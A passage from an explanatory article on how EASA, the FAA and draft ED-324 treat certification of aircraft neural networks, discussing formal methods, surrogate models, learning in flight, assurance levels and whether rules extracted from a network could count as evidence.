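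Issue 02 is more specific about formal methods than the FAA's roadmap or the draft of ED-324, at least as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them. EASA considers formal methods promising for showing robustness in adverse conditions, but limited for now to local evaluations. This view is too pessimistic for small networks with meaningful inputs, because solvers have proved properties of ACAS Xu over whole ranges of distances and speeds. EASA also expects engineers to need specialised methods, such as formal ones, to verify that a network keeps its important properties when it is converted to run on the aircraft's computer. Engineers could include proved rules among those properties and check them again after the conversion.

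Issue 02 also has objectives for surrogate models, but there the term means a learned model that replaces a slower, usually physics-based simulation. Applicants should document the accuracy and fidelity of the original simulation and address any uncertainty the surrogate adds, because the surrogate is "another step away from reality". It would be reasonable to expect the same of an applicant who submits a fitted rule set as a description of a network.

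None of these documents provides a way to certify a network that learns in flight, like the one on NASA's F-15. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation, and its first approvals are for the fixed kind. EASA's guidance likewise separates training from operation and focuses on a fixed model. Under draft ED-324, engineers train and verify a model before implementing it. Issue 03 includes reinforcement learning, but that doesn't by itself allow learning in flight, because reinforcement learning can take place entirely before deployment. Extracting rules repeatedly to follow a network's changes, as Darrah and colleagues suggested, therefore has no obvious place in current certification.

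Criticality is another obstacle. Aviation standards assign assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. EASA initially accepts machine learning only at level C or lower, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first release of ED-324 will cover only levels C and D. A network that an aircraft's control depended on would probably need level A or B.

### Would extracted rules be accepted as evidence?

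EASA's objectives for verifying a trained model do not list extracted rules as acceptable evidence, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe no provision for them in the FAA's roadmap or the draft of ED-324. Applicants could still propose extracted rules as evidence, since EASA and the FAA both handle early projects case by case.

One completed FAA case shows what such a proposal might involve. Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore the advice. The function is at level D. Collins submitted test results and a description of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process. The FAA approved a paper explaining how such evidence could satisfy the existing requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention extracted rules among the evidence.

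Proved rules might nevertheless suit the FAA's approach. The agency has criticised the draft of ED-324 for focusing on how developers build a model instead of evaluating the model they deploy. It wants evidence about characteristics such as the model's behaviour inside and outside its intended operating conditions and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. A rule proved to hold for the deployed network could provide such evidence for every input it covers, while a fitted rule could only suggest where to look for it.
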